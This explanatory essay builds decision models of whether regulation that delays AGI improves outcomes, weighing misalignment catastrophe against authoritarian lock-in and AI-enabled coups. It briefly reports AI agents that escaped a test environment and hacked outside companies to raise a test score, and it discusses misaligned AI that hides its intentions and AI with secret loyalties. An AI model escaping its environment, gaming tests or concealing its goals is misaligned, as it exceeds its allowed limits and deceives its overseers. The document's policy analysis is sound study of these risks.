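# Would regulation that delays AI lead to better outcomes? Decision models of alignment time and authoritarian risk

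## The choice and the basic calculation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Nobody yet has a dependable way to align such systems, which means making them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result could be a misalignment catastrophe, in which AI pursuing other goals causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from people.

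Regulation might help by giving developers more time to make AI safe. A law can require safety tests or a licence before release, or forbid some kinds of AI, and any of these may push AGI later. Delay means the time a policy adds before anyone deploys AGI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives the basic argument for delay in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that safety research takes time, and if developers don't have enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe, humanity is destroyed. This holds even if AI systems do most of the research, since they need time too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

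Delay also carries political risks. To slow AI down, a government needs powers to inspect data centres, monitor the computation used to train new models and stop projects, and it could abuse those powers. If one country slows down and an authoritarian rival does not, the rival may reach AGI first. Either could lead to an authoritarian outcome, meaning lasting rule by a person or small group whom the governed cannot remove. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws to slow AI but rejected a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named a similar pair of dangers: people losing control of AI, and one person or company holding too much power.

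As of late 2026, three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Some heads of AI companies also now want to slow their own companies' AI development. Democrats will have a chance to legislate when they retake Congress next year, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but President Donald Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

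### The decision tree

A decision model uses conditional probability and expected value to turn this argument into a calculation. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, such as catastrophe given regulation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, includes a "conditional doom risk" that is separate from how soon AGI arrives. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. These probabilities have to be judgements about evidence, since there are no past AGIs to count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly defines expected value using the probabilities that an idealised observer would hold at the time.

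The tree begins with the government's choice of whether to regulate. Either choice can lead to a misalignment catastrophe, which ends the branch. If there is no catastrophe, the branch forks again into an authoritarian outcome or a good future.

The authoritarian fork comes after the catastrophe fork because a misalignment catastrophe would leave no human in charge. The question of who rules therefore arises only if catastrophe is avoided. Success at alignment arguably makes that question more pressing, because an AI that reliably does what its users intend gives great power to those users, whoever they are.

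Three letters are enough to describe the tree:

- *m* is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe.
- *a* is the probability of an authoritarian outcome, given that there is no catastrophe.
- *v* is the value of the authoritarian outcome, on a scale where a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

People disagree widely about *v*. A value of 0 means lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, and a negative value means it is worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that humanity could lose most of its expected value under a stable global totalitarian regime, even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. This supports a *v* near 0 for the worst cases. A regime that permanently held 1% of all resources would be a much smaller loss, with a *v* close to 1. Carlsmith suspects that some people in AI safety dismiss the issue because they doubt that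 permanent authoritarianism could be remotely comparable to extinction, which amounts to assuming a high *v*. He does not think the evidence or the ethics justify ignoring it.

The formula follows in two steps. Suppose first that there is no catastrophe. The future is then worth *v* with probability *a* and 1 with probability 1 − *a*, so its expected value is

*av* + (1 − *a*) = 1 − *a*(1 − *v*)

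The term 1 − *v* is what the world loses if it ends up with the authoritarian outcome instead of the good one. Now put the catastrophe back. It has probability *m* and value 0, so it adds nothing, and the rest of the tree keeps only the remaining probability, 1 − *m*:

**Expected value = (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*(1 − *v*))**

Regulation can change *m* and *a*, while *v* stays the same on both branches. Write *m*₀ and *a*₀ for the probabilities without regulation and *m*₁ and *a*₁ for the probabilities with it. Regulation is the better choice when

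(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *a*₁(1 − *v*)) > (1 − *m*₀)(1 − *a*₀(1 − *v*))

A break-even point is the value of an input at which the two sides are equal. The most useful one for this dispute is the highest *a*₁ that regulation can bring with it before it stops being worthwhile. Solving for it gives

***a*₁ at break-even = *r* × *a*₀ + (1 − *r*)/(1 − *v*), where *r* = (1 − *m*₀)/(1 − *m*₁)**

The ratio *r* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without regulation divided by the chance with it. The more regulation helps with alignment, the smaller *r* is, and the more authoritarian risk the policy can carry and still be the better choice. In a similar, earlier break-even calculation, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) works out how much misalignment risk would leave a benevolent planner indifferent between having transformative AI and not having it ("p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of an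 AI catastrophe).

AI can concentrate power without regulation too, so *a*₀ is above zero and regulation is not responsible for all of *a*₁. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strict treaty and concedes that authoritarians could misuse parts of it, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But it argues that the default path carries far more authoritarian risk, because whoever first builds an aligned superintelligence may gain enormous power. If that is right, *a*₁ is lower than *a*₀ and regulation helps at both forks. There is a tradeoff, and a use for the break-even formula, only if regulation raises *a*. Carlsmith is less sure, and thinks it is unclear whether some kinds of restraint have a good or bad net effect on concentration of power.

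### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any source. Suppose that without regulation *m* is 30% and *a* is 10%. Regulation allows enough safety research to cut *m* by a quarter, to 22.5%, but its enforcement powers raise *a* by half, to 15%. Suppose also that *v* is 0, which treats tyranny as being as bad as extinction.

| Ending | Value | Without regulation | With regulation |
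| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment catastrophe | 0 | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Authoritarian outcome | 0 | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| Good future | 1 | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| **Expected value** | | **0.630** | **0.659** |

When *v* is 0, the expected value equals the probability of the good future. This is 0.659 with regulation and 0.630 without it, so regulation is the better choice. Regulation also raises the overall probability of an authoritarian outcome from 7.0% to 11.6%, an increase of about two thirds, although *a* rises by only half. The rest of the increase occurs because some of the worlds that regulation saves from catastrophe become authoritarian.

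The ratio *r* is 0.70/0.775, or about 0.903, so the break-even value of *a*₁ is 0.903 × 10% + 9.7%, or 18.7%. Regulation could therefore nearly double the conditional risk of authoritarian rule and still break even. The example already assumes a risk of 15%, which leaves a margin of less than four percentage points, and nobody can estimate this probability to within four points.

The limit also moves with *v*:

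| Value of the authoritarian outcome (*v*) | Expected value without regulation | Expected value with regulation | Highest *a* at which regulation breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 15.5% |
| 0 | 0.630 | 0.659 | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.717 | 28.4% |

If lasting tyranny is worse than extinction, with *v* at −0.5, the two choices are almost tied, and half a percentage point more authoritarian risk would reverse the result. If tyranny is halfway between extinction and a good future, regulation could raise *a* to 28.4% before it stopped being the better choice. Once *v* is above roughly 0.89, no increase in *a* can overturn the case for regulation, because even certain tyranny would be less bad than the extra catastrophe risk from not regulating. Two people who agree on every probability in the example can therefore disagree about the policy simply because they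 differ on how bad a government that can't be removed would be.

### What the one-step model hides

The tree shows *m* falling from 30% to 22.5%, but not how long this takes or when the delay comes. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On his account, today's models give researchers plenty to work on, so a year's delay now would lower *m* by more than a year's delay then. Carlsmith raises a reason to delay early, which is that waiting would become more dangerous if AI spread the ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improved.

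The single "Regulate" branch also covers policies of very different lengths. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), while a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The same *m*₁ and *a*₁ are unlikely to fit both.

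*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first AGI might be safe enough and that catastrophic misalignment might appear later, in more powerful systems, so *m* has to cover both the first AGI and those later systems. The tree also has no branch for other disasters, such as catastrophic misuse of AI or war between great powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names both as outcomes to avoid, along with loss of control and authoritarian lock-in, and regulation could plausibly affect the risk of either misuse or war.

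Rivals can reverse the effect of regulation on *m*. Carlsmith gives an example, with made-up numbers, of two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. So *m* rises by ten points if your country holds back alone, and falls by forty if both hold back. A single figure for "*m* with regulation" therefore depends on a forecast of what the other country will do, and the tree doesn't show that forecast.

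The effect on *a* depends on rivals in the same way. If the United States slows down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so they may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work. The article concludes that restricting American companies' inputs, such as computing power, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding finished models back for testing would probably preserve the real gap. This forecast covers only two countries and two kinds of slowdown, but it shows that a unilateral delay would not necessarily let an authoritarian state reach AGI first.

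The one-step model also assumes that the government chooses once, before it has learned anything. Instead of a single pause, Carlsmith would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability, set standards that developers must meet before they go on, and can change as evidence about the risks comes in. Much of a law's value may then come from making it possible to stop later, which he calls "building the brakes", even if nobody stops now. A model with a single choice about regulation leaves out that value. It may also leave out a danger, because powers that a legislature grants for a few years can outlast their purpose. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses as one protection. A government can relax a safety rule that turns out to be too strict, but learning is of little use after an authoritarian outcome, which by definition the governed cannot undo.

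Finally, scoring a good future as 1 involves an unstated decision about whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on an impersonal view the welfare of possible future people counts too. The tree gives the good future the same score whether it arrives next year or in fifty years, yet many people now alive would be dead by the later date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who maintain that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies. He replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

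Carlsmith, who considers leaving out future people a glaring moral omission, roughly estimates how much a year of delay must lower misalignment risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he supposes that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, the reduction must be between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, with the low end applying to civilisation's survival and the high end to the survival of people alive today. In the worked example, leaving aside its authoritarian branch, regulation that takes three years to lower *m* by 7.5 points gains 2.5 points a year, which is enough by either standard. If it takes twenty years, the gain is under 0.4 points a year, which is still enough to protect civilisation's future but doesn't make up for the deaths of people alive today.

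## How extra time lowers the risk from misaligned AI

The decision tree takes the fall in *m* as given. Calculating that fall from the length of a delay requires a function for how fast research reduces the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. In the main examples from the models below, one extra year of research removes anywhere from about 2% to about 64% of the risk. Nobody has measured the true figure.

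### One percentage point a year

The simplest function relating risk to extra time is a straight line. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about 1%. His reasoning shows that he means one percentage point.

McAleese first estimates the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks it could be 90% or higher with no alignment work. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%, but he assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce it. Researchers had done only limited alignment work by 2022, so McAleese chooses a number in between, 50%. He then guesses that solving alignment would take about 50 years, which implies that the risk would fall by about one percentage point a year.

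McAleese argues that progress may slow down because researchers solve the easy problems first. It may also speed up, because the field is growing and because its work becomes more relevant as AI gets closer to superintelligence and researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. He doesn't know how these effects combine and guesses that progress is roughly linear overall. He admits that all of this is very uncertain, but argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for comparing existential risks, because they differ by several orders of magnitude.

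McAleese's rule is to delay superintelligence for as long as each year of research reduces AI risk by more than the year adds in risk from other sources. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from those other dangers, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. On Ord's figures, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar risks add up to 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of a percentage point. If these were the only other risks, McAleese thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years.

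New technologies such as engineered pathogens are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% over the century, nearly as much as for AI. Spread evenly, that would be 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below one point (McAleese does not make this calculation, and the risk may instead arrive all at once when someone invents the technology). McAleese concludes that one more year of delay is probably worthwhile but that hundreds of years are not. If returns to research diminish, a year of research will eventually remove less risk than a year of delay adds.

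### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder built a model in 2021 that locates this point. He assumes a constant rate of safety progress, meaning that research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. His model needs four quantities:

- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence today.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress.
- *h* is the hazard rate of all other existential catastrophes, meaning the probability per year that one happens, given that none has happened yet.
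- *t* is the length of the wait in years.

Humanity survives the wait with probability exp(−*ht*). By then research has cut the risk of launching to *p*₀·exp(−*rt*). A good future requires surviving both, so

**Chance of a good future = exp(−*ht*)(1 − *p*₀·exp(−*rt*))**

To find the best launch date, write *p* for the risk of launching at time *t*, and differentiate. The chance of a good future changes at the rate

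exp(−*ht*)(*rp* − *h*(1 − *p*))

Here *rp* is the AI risk that research removes per year, and *h*(1 − *p*) is the chance of a good future that other catastrophes take away per year. Waiting helps while *rp* is larger. The two are equal when

***p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)**

This is the highest AI risk at which humanity should launch. In Binder's example, AI risk falls by 10% a year and other catastrophes have a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. Because *r* is a continuous rate, a 10% yearly fall means *r* = −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The target is therefore 0.001/0.106, or 0.94%. If AI risk starts at an illustrative 20%, reaching the target takes ln(0.20/0.0094)/0.105, or about 29 years.

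| Wait (years) | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

The exact launch date matters less than the rate of progress, *r*. The first ten years of waiting bring three quarters of the gain, and launching nine years too soon loses less than one percentage point. If *r* is 0.05, the best wait grows to 46 years. If *r* is below 0.004, research is so slow that launching at once is best, even with a 20% risk of catastrophe.

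The answer also depends on whose survival *h* describes. A government that fears destruction in a war may face a higher hazard than humanity does. If its hazard were 1% a year, it would launch after eight years, when AI risk had fallen to 8.7%. Binder points out that sharing safety techniques can therefore backfire. If a technique cut the risk from 10% to 5%, this government could decide to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

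Binder's model has no authoritarian outcome. We could add one, though he does not, by assuming that enforcing the delay brings a yearly chance of lasting tyranny and valuing tyranny at zero, like extinction. This chance would add to *h*. At 0.4% a year, it would halve the best wait, to 14 years. The extended model would still leave out any tyranny that begins after launch.

### What a year of delay contains

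McAleese and Binder both measure time in calendar years, but research also depends on people, computers and AI models to study. A year with ten thousand people working on alignment should achieve more than a year with ten. Even a long pause might bring little progress if it also kept safety researchers away from the newest models.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is more optimistic about what even one extra year could bring. She points out that it adds eight billion person-years of human activity, of which only a tiny part needs to be useful. This count is generous, since very few of those people work on AI safety. She also argues that gaining one year may lead to more, because relations between countries change and public opinion can move quickly. These reasons don't depend on the number of researchers.

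AI systems that do alignment research may change this calculation most. Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that such automated research helps a lot. If AI can do in a month what people would do in years, McAleese's 50-year estimate is far too long. But the same systems can speed up capability research, and developers would have to check alignment work done by systems that might be misaligned. How much an extra year achieves would then depend on how companies use their computing power.

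### Dividing compute between safety and capabilities

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

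Gan, an economist, takes the main risk judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's worked example gives a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if development proceeds at full speed, and about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce the risk by that much. Each month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which compounds to 64% over a year. This rate of progress is about ten times Binder's. In Binder's formula, with a starting risk of 20%, it would shorten the wait from 29 years to about five. Gan presents these numbers as implications of one scenario, not as estimates.

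In this model, safety learning depends on both effort and time. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since the company learns from watching the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling that share raises total learning by only 50%. Some of the danger builds up each month that a dangerous model is in use, and the rest comes from each step to a stronger model. Slowing down gives research more time before each step, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer.

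A regulator tries to minimise the risk while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| Safety gets a steady 14.8% of compute, with the extra taken from customers | 58% | None |
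| Same cost to customers, with most safety work done early | 51% | None |
| Same cost, with cuts to capability research also allowed | 50–51% | Up to 0.5 months |
| Six times the cost, with cuts to capability research also allowed | 15–21% | 3–5 months |

The ranges depend on how much compute customers can use once capability research no longer needs it. The best policy for spending early starts with over a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

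The regulation increases safety research and lowers the risk by 24 points without delaying any new capability. A government would not need the power to stop frontier AI development, but it would still need to check how companies use their chips. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

This result depends on where the extra safety compute comes from. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the work was finished, slowing capability research would keep a lot of compute from them, so the extra safety compute should come from customers' current share. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research too. Some should also come from capability research if it starts with more than 64% of compute, regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan thinks this may already be the case at Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute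 spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, according to the company's accounts. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

The results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research raises the risk, because the added exposure to danger outweighs the added learning. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. In a variant where the danger continues, giving safety a steady 14.5% of compute leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than full speed. In another variant, the output of safety research grows with the company's total compute, as it might if AI systems did the research, and the full-speed risk falls from 75% to 59%. None of the variants includes a rival that responds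 or an authoritarian outcome.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Chipmakers may keep making chips during a pause. When it ends, developers could use the stockpile to advance quickly, which would cancel some of the time gained. McAleese thinks this "hardware overhang" would be harmful on balance. Cheaper computing power would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones with no money for safety teams, and governments would find them harder to monitor. The growth of compute also makes a pause less stable. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader when a pause begins, but only 5.7 months after two years in which everyone complied.

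*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the objection in the same 18-month scenario, under the extreme assumption that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The pause itself adds little risk because the first model is fairly safe, and afterwards the company has more compute, so it spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the company would be waiting with a much more dangerous model.

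Gan assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed, while people who worry about stockpiled chips expect a rushed step to be more dangerous. If they are right, the jump after a pause could raise the risk.

A regulator could prevent the jump by keeping limits in place after the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that restarts a year late can follow its old path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The risk is 15% if the company does this after pausing at the start and using its research compute for safety during the pause, compared with 20% if it pauses from month 1.5 and then puts half its compute back into capability research. Some of the difference may come from when the pause starts. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress.

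### Pausing early or late

If countries and companies can delay AI for only a limited time, they have to decide when to do it. Grace describes the argument that a developer with a small lead should save its delay until AI is more advanced, because safety research may work better on more advanced systems. This argument fits Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth slowing down for.

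Stronger models also produce evidence that may persuade people to pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a test. Weaker models could not have produced this evidence. Altman later said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. That time would lower the risk by allowing better defences as well as better alignment.

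Grace doesn't find the case for waiting decisive and thinks it could go either way. One reply is that the amount of delay may not be fixed, since an early pause might win support for a longer one. Another comes from Gan's earlier paper, which extends Binder's condition to give the value of one month's pause:

**Value of a month = (fraction of later hazard that a month's research removes) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still for a month)**

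Hazard here means the hazard rate added up over time, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A month's pause at the start is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value then falls, turning negative just before month 16 of 18, because by then the current model is already dangerous and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so a regulator who waits for the best moment to pause could easily miss it.

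That calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout, which supporters of a late pause deny. Gan therefore tries other assumptions, for a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
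| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting many months is worthwhile only if research becomes much more productive and early findings stop working on later models. Even then, it gains about three points. A larger rise in productivity would strengthen the case for waiting, and so could Bostrom's version, in which safety progress moves at different speeds in different phases.

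Even the earliest pause in these calculations is late by the standards of 2023. Gan's month zero is when AI can first fully automate software engineering, so the results don't cover pauses that start years earlier. They are evidence against waiting much longer to pause once such a system exists.

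## How regulation can raise or lower the risk of authoritarian rule

Someone has to enforce a law that makes AI companies wait, and the powers of enforcement can affect who rules afterwards. In the decision tree this effect appears in *a*, the conditional probability of an authoritarian outcome. Regulation can change *a* by four routes:

- A government abuses its powers of enforcement, for example by turning inspections of data centres against its opponents.
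- An authoritarian state reaches AGI first because other countries slowed down.
- Officials, or a company that holds a licence, use their exclusive access to advanced AI to seize power.
- Regulation prevents a seizure of power that an unregulated race would have allowed.

Only the prevented seizure lowers *a*. A victory for an authoritarian rival counts towards *a* even if every democracy keeps its own constitution. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, argues that a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free.

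Licensing creates a risk of exclusive access because it deliberately limits who may build or use the strongest models. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The profile also includes a fictional scenario in which government control helps a company gain power. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly steer its decisions in the company's favour.

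Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought wrote a paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could enable such a seizure, and he discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse, but AI systems that do their jobs might not. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Military AI could be openly loyal to one leader instead of the law, developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that testers fail to find, or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's.

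Some rules would make all three harder. 80,000 Hours suggests audits for secret loyalties, protection for whistleblowers, public information about what AI systems can do, and access to the best models for legislators and auditors. Few of these would delay AGI much, so a law could lower *a* without adding time for alignment. A badly designed pause could add time but also raise *a*.

Measures against one danger can also worsen another. The 2030 essay argues that restricting access to models, research and open-source software protects against misuse but concentrates power, so it recommends narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) agrees that some social interventions lower one risk and raise the other, but concludes that many reduce both or at least move them in the same direction. It also argues that social conditions affect misuse more than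 a sudden takeover by AI, because no social arrangement could restrain a powerful enough model after its release. If that is right, rules about how people use AI affect *a* more than *m*.

### Why only the difference counts

Since *a*₀ is already above zero, a policy should answer only for the risk it adds. Suppose for simplicity that regulation leaves *m* unchanged. The expected value then changes by

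**(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)(*a*₀ − *a*₁)**

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 30%, *v* is 0 and regulation raises *a* from 10% to 12%. The loss is then 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4 percentage points. A critic who blamed regulation for the whole 12% would put the loss at 8.4 points, six times too high. A supporter who counted no loss because tyranny is possible without regulation would ignore the 2-point increase in *a*.

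The effect of regulation on authoritarian risk is hard to estimate because governments would want AI even without regulation. They could fund secret projects, buy military systems or take over a company. Some of the powers used to enforce regulation might also exist without it. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that solving alignment for one system would not stop careless people from building an unsafe one. Governments would still have to keep almost everyone away from the technology, using nearly the same controls that a general pause requires. On this view, a pause adds little authoritarian risk.

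One commenter on that essay disputes the premise, arguing that aligned AI could do research, run industry and provide security, so whoever had it first could stay far ahead of any unsafe system that appeared later. If so, a permanent ban would be unnecessary, and all the authoritarian risk from the controls needed for a long pause would count against regulation. According to the treaty proposal described earlier, however, the present course carries far more authoritarian risk than regulation would.

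A coup could also raise *m*. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and security, and would have fewer people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could exploit that position. Regulation that prevented such a coup would lower *m* as well as *a*. The tree can represent the reduction in *m* only if the estimate of *m*₁ includes this effect.

### The argument against draconian controls

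The strictest proposals would give governments control over most of the world's computing power. Opponents argue that whoever held this control could use it to set up a permanent dictatorship, and that this danger may be greater than the one the proposals are meant to prevent.

Strictly enforcing controls on AI chips would intrude on a great deal of ordinary life, because chips have countless legitimate uses and nobody knows how to detect the dangerous computations while leaving the others private. Supporters of strict control often compare chips to uranium, but uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a country isn't making bombs without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. Controlling chips would also be valuable to a ruler for reasons unrelated to safety, since every industry needs them.

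The controls would probably have to become stricter over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips make it easier to train a given system. If the computation required halved every year, for example, a secret project would need only 1/256 as much after eight years. A regulator that began by watching a few enormous data centres would end up watching small companies, and might also try to restrict what researchers publish. This argument applies much more strongly to a pause of several decades than to one of a year or two.

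A short pause may not stay short, though. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its oldest nuclear plants. The moratorium became part of a complete phase-out. If a law keeps a pause in place until an AI system is proven safe, the pause may never end, because a misaligned system could hide its intentions. But temporary limits on research do sometimes end as planned. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

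The economist Bryan Caplan worries about the motive for such controls as well as the powers themselves. An earlier edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his view that fascism and communism both spread the idea that only great sacrifice and total control could overcome a grave danger to the world. Fear of a man-made pandemic, or of AI, could serve the same purpose. Caplan therefore opposes merging countries into larger political unions, even to deal with shared dangers.

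*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression under regulation, and that only some companies and researchers would lose options. A commenter on the essay was not persuaded, arguing that stopping all unauthorised AI for centuries would take a state more stable than any in history. The commenter also could not see how to design an enforcement system that could do this without also being able to silence dissidents. Neither the essay nor the commenter establishes how much risk a milder system would bring. Even opponents of draconian control accept some export restrictions and rules that make chip sellers check who their customers are.

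### Tabarrok's objection and the replies

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, objected to AI regulation because politicians care mainly about what happens within their borders and before their terms end, while existential risk is global and long-term. A commenter asked why anyone would then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies have more reason to look ahead, because an asset's price today reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing similar to sell. He accepted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but questioned whether governments would improve them.

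The farm example doesn't apply well to extinction. Buyers can inspect worn-out soil and pay less for it, but if a company caused extinction, no buyers would be left to penalize it. The commenter also pointed out that if politicians followed only their own interests, democracy would be pointless.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that supporters of regulation already know that it often fails or serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, but want to try anyway because they think an unregulated world is even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts this reasoning. He thinks the rules favoured by people who put the chance of doom above 80% could themselves cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments are worse at alignment than companies. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% might reasonably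 oppose those rules.

The break-even formula shows how large this disagreement can be. Suppose regulation cuts *m* by a quarter, *a*₀ is 10% and *v* is 0, all illustrative values. If *m* starts at 80%, regulation is worthwhile as long as *a*₁ stays below 55%. If *m* starts at 10%, the limit is 12.4%. Two people could therefore agree on how well regulation works and how much it endangers democracy but disagree on whether it is worthwhile, because one would accept an increase in authoritarian risk of up to 45 percentage points and the other only 2.4.

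Kokotajlo supports some regulation, partly because he expects it to reduce the risk of totalitarianism. At a minimum, he wants companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that no AGI project stays secret, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems have the intended goals. His maximum proposal is a single AGI project at the United Nations, with many countries voting on each large training run. Reporting rules are the clearest case of regulation that reduces the risk, since a group that plans to seize power with AI would want to hide how capable its systems are, and the rules don't require control over anyone else's computers. The UN project would concentrate much more power, and its safety would depend on whether the member countries could check one another.

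Kokotajlo and a critic both worry that a pause would exempt the largest companies. The critic predicts a selective pause, in which ordinary developers stop while governments and these companies continue, and expects such closed development to end in totalitarian rule. Kokotajlo fears that large companies will shape the rules to exempt themselves. He concludes that a pause should cover them first, and thinks that a simple pause is harder to corrupt than a complicated set of tests. A pause that exempts the leading developers could add little time for alignment and still raise *a*, the risk of authoritarian rule.

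### What the published probabilities measure

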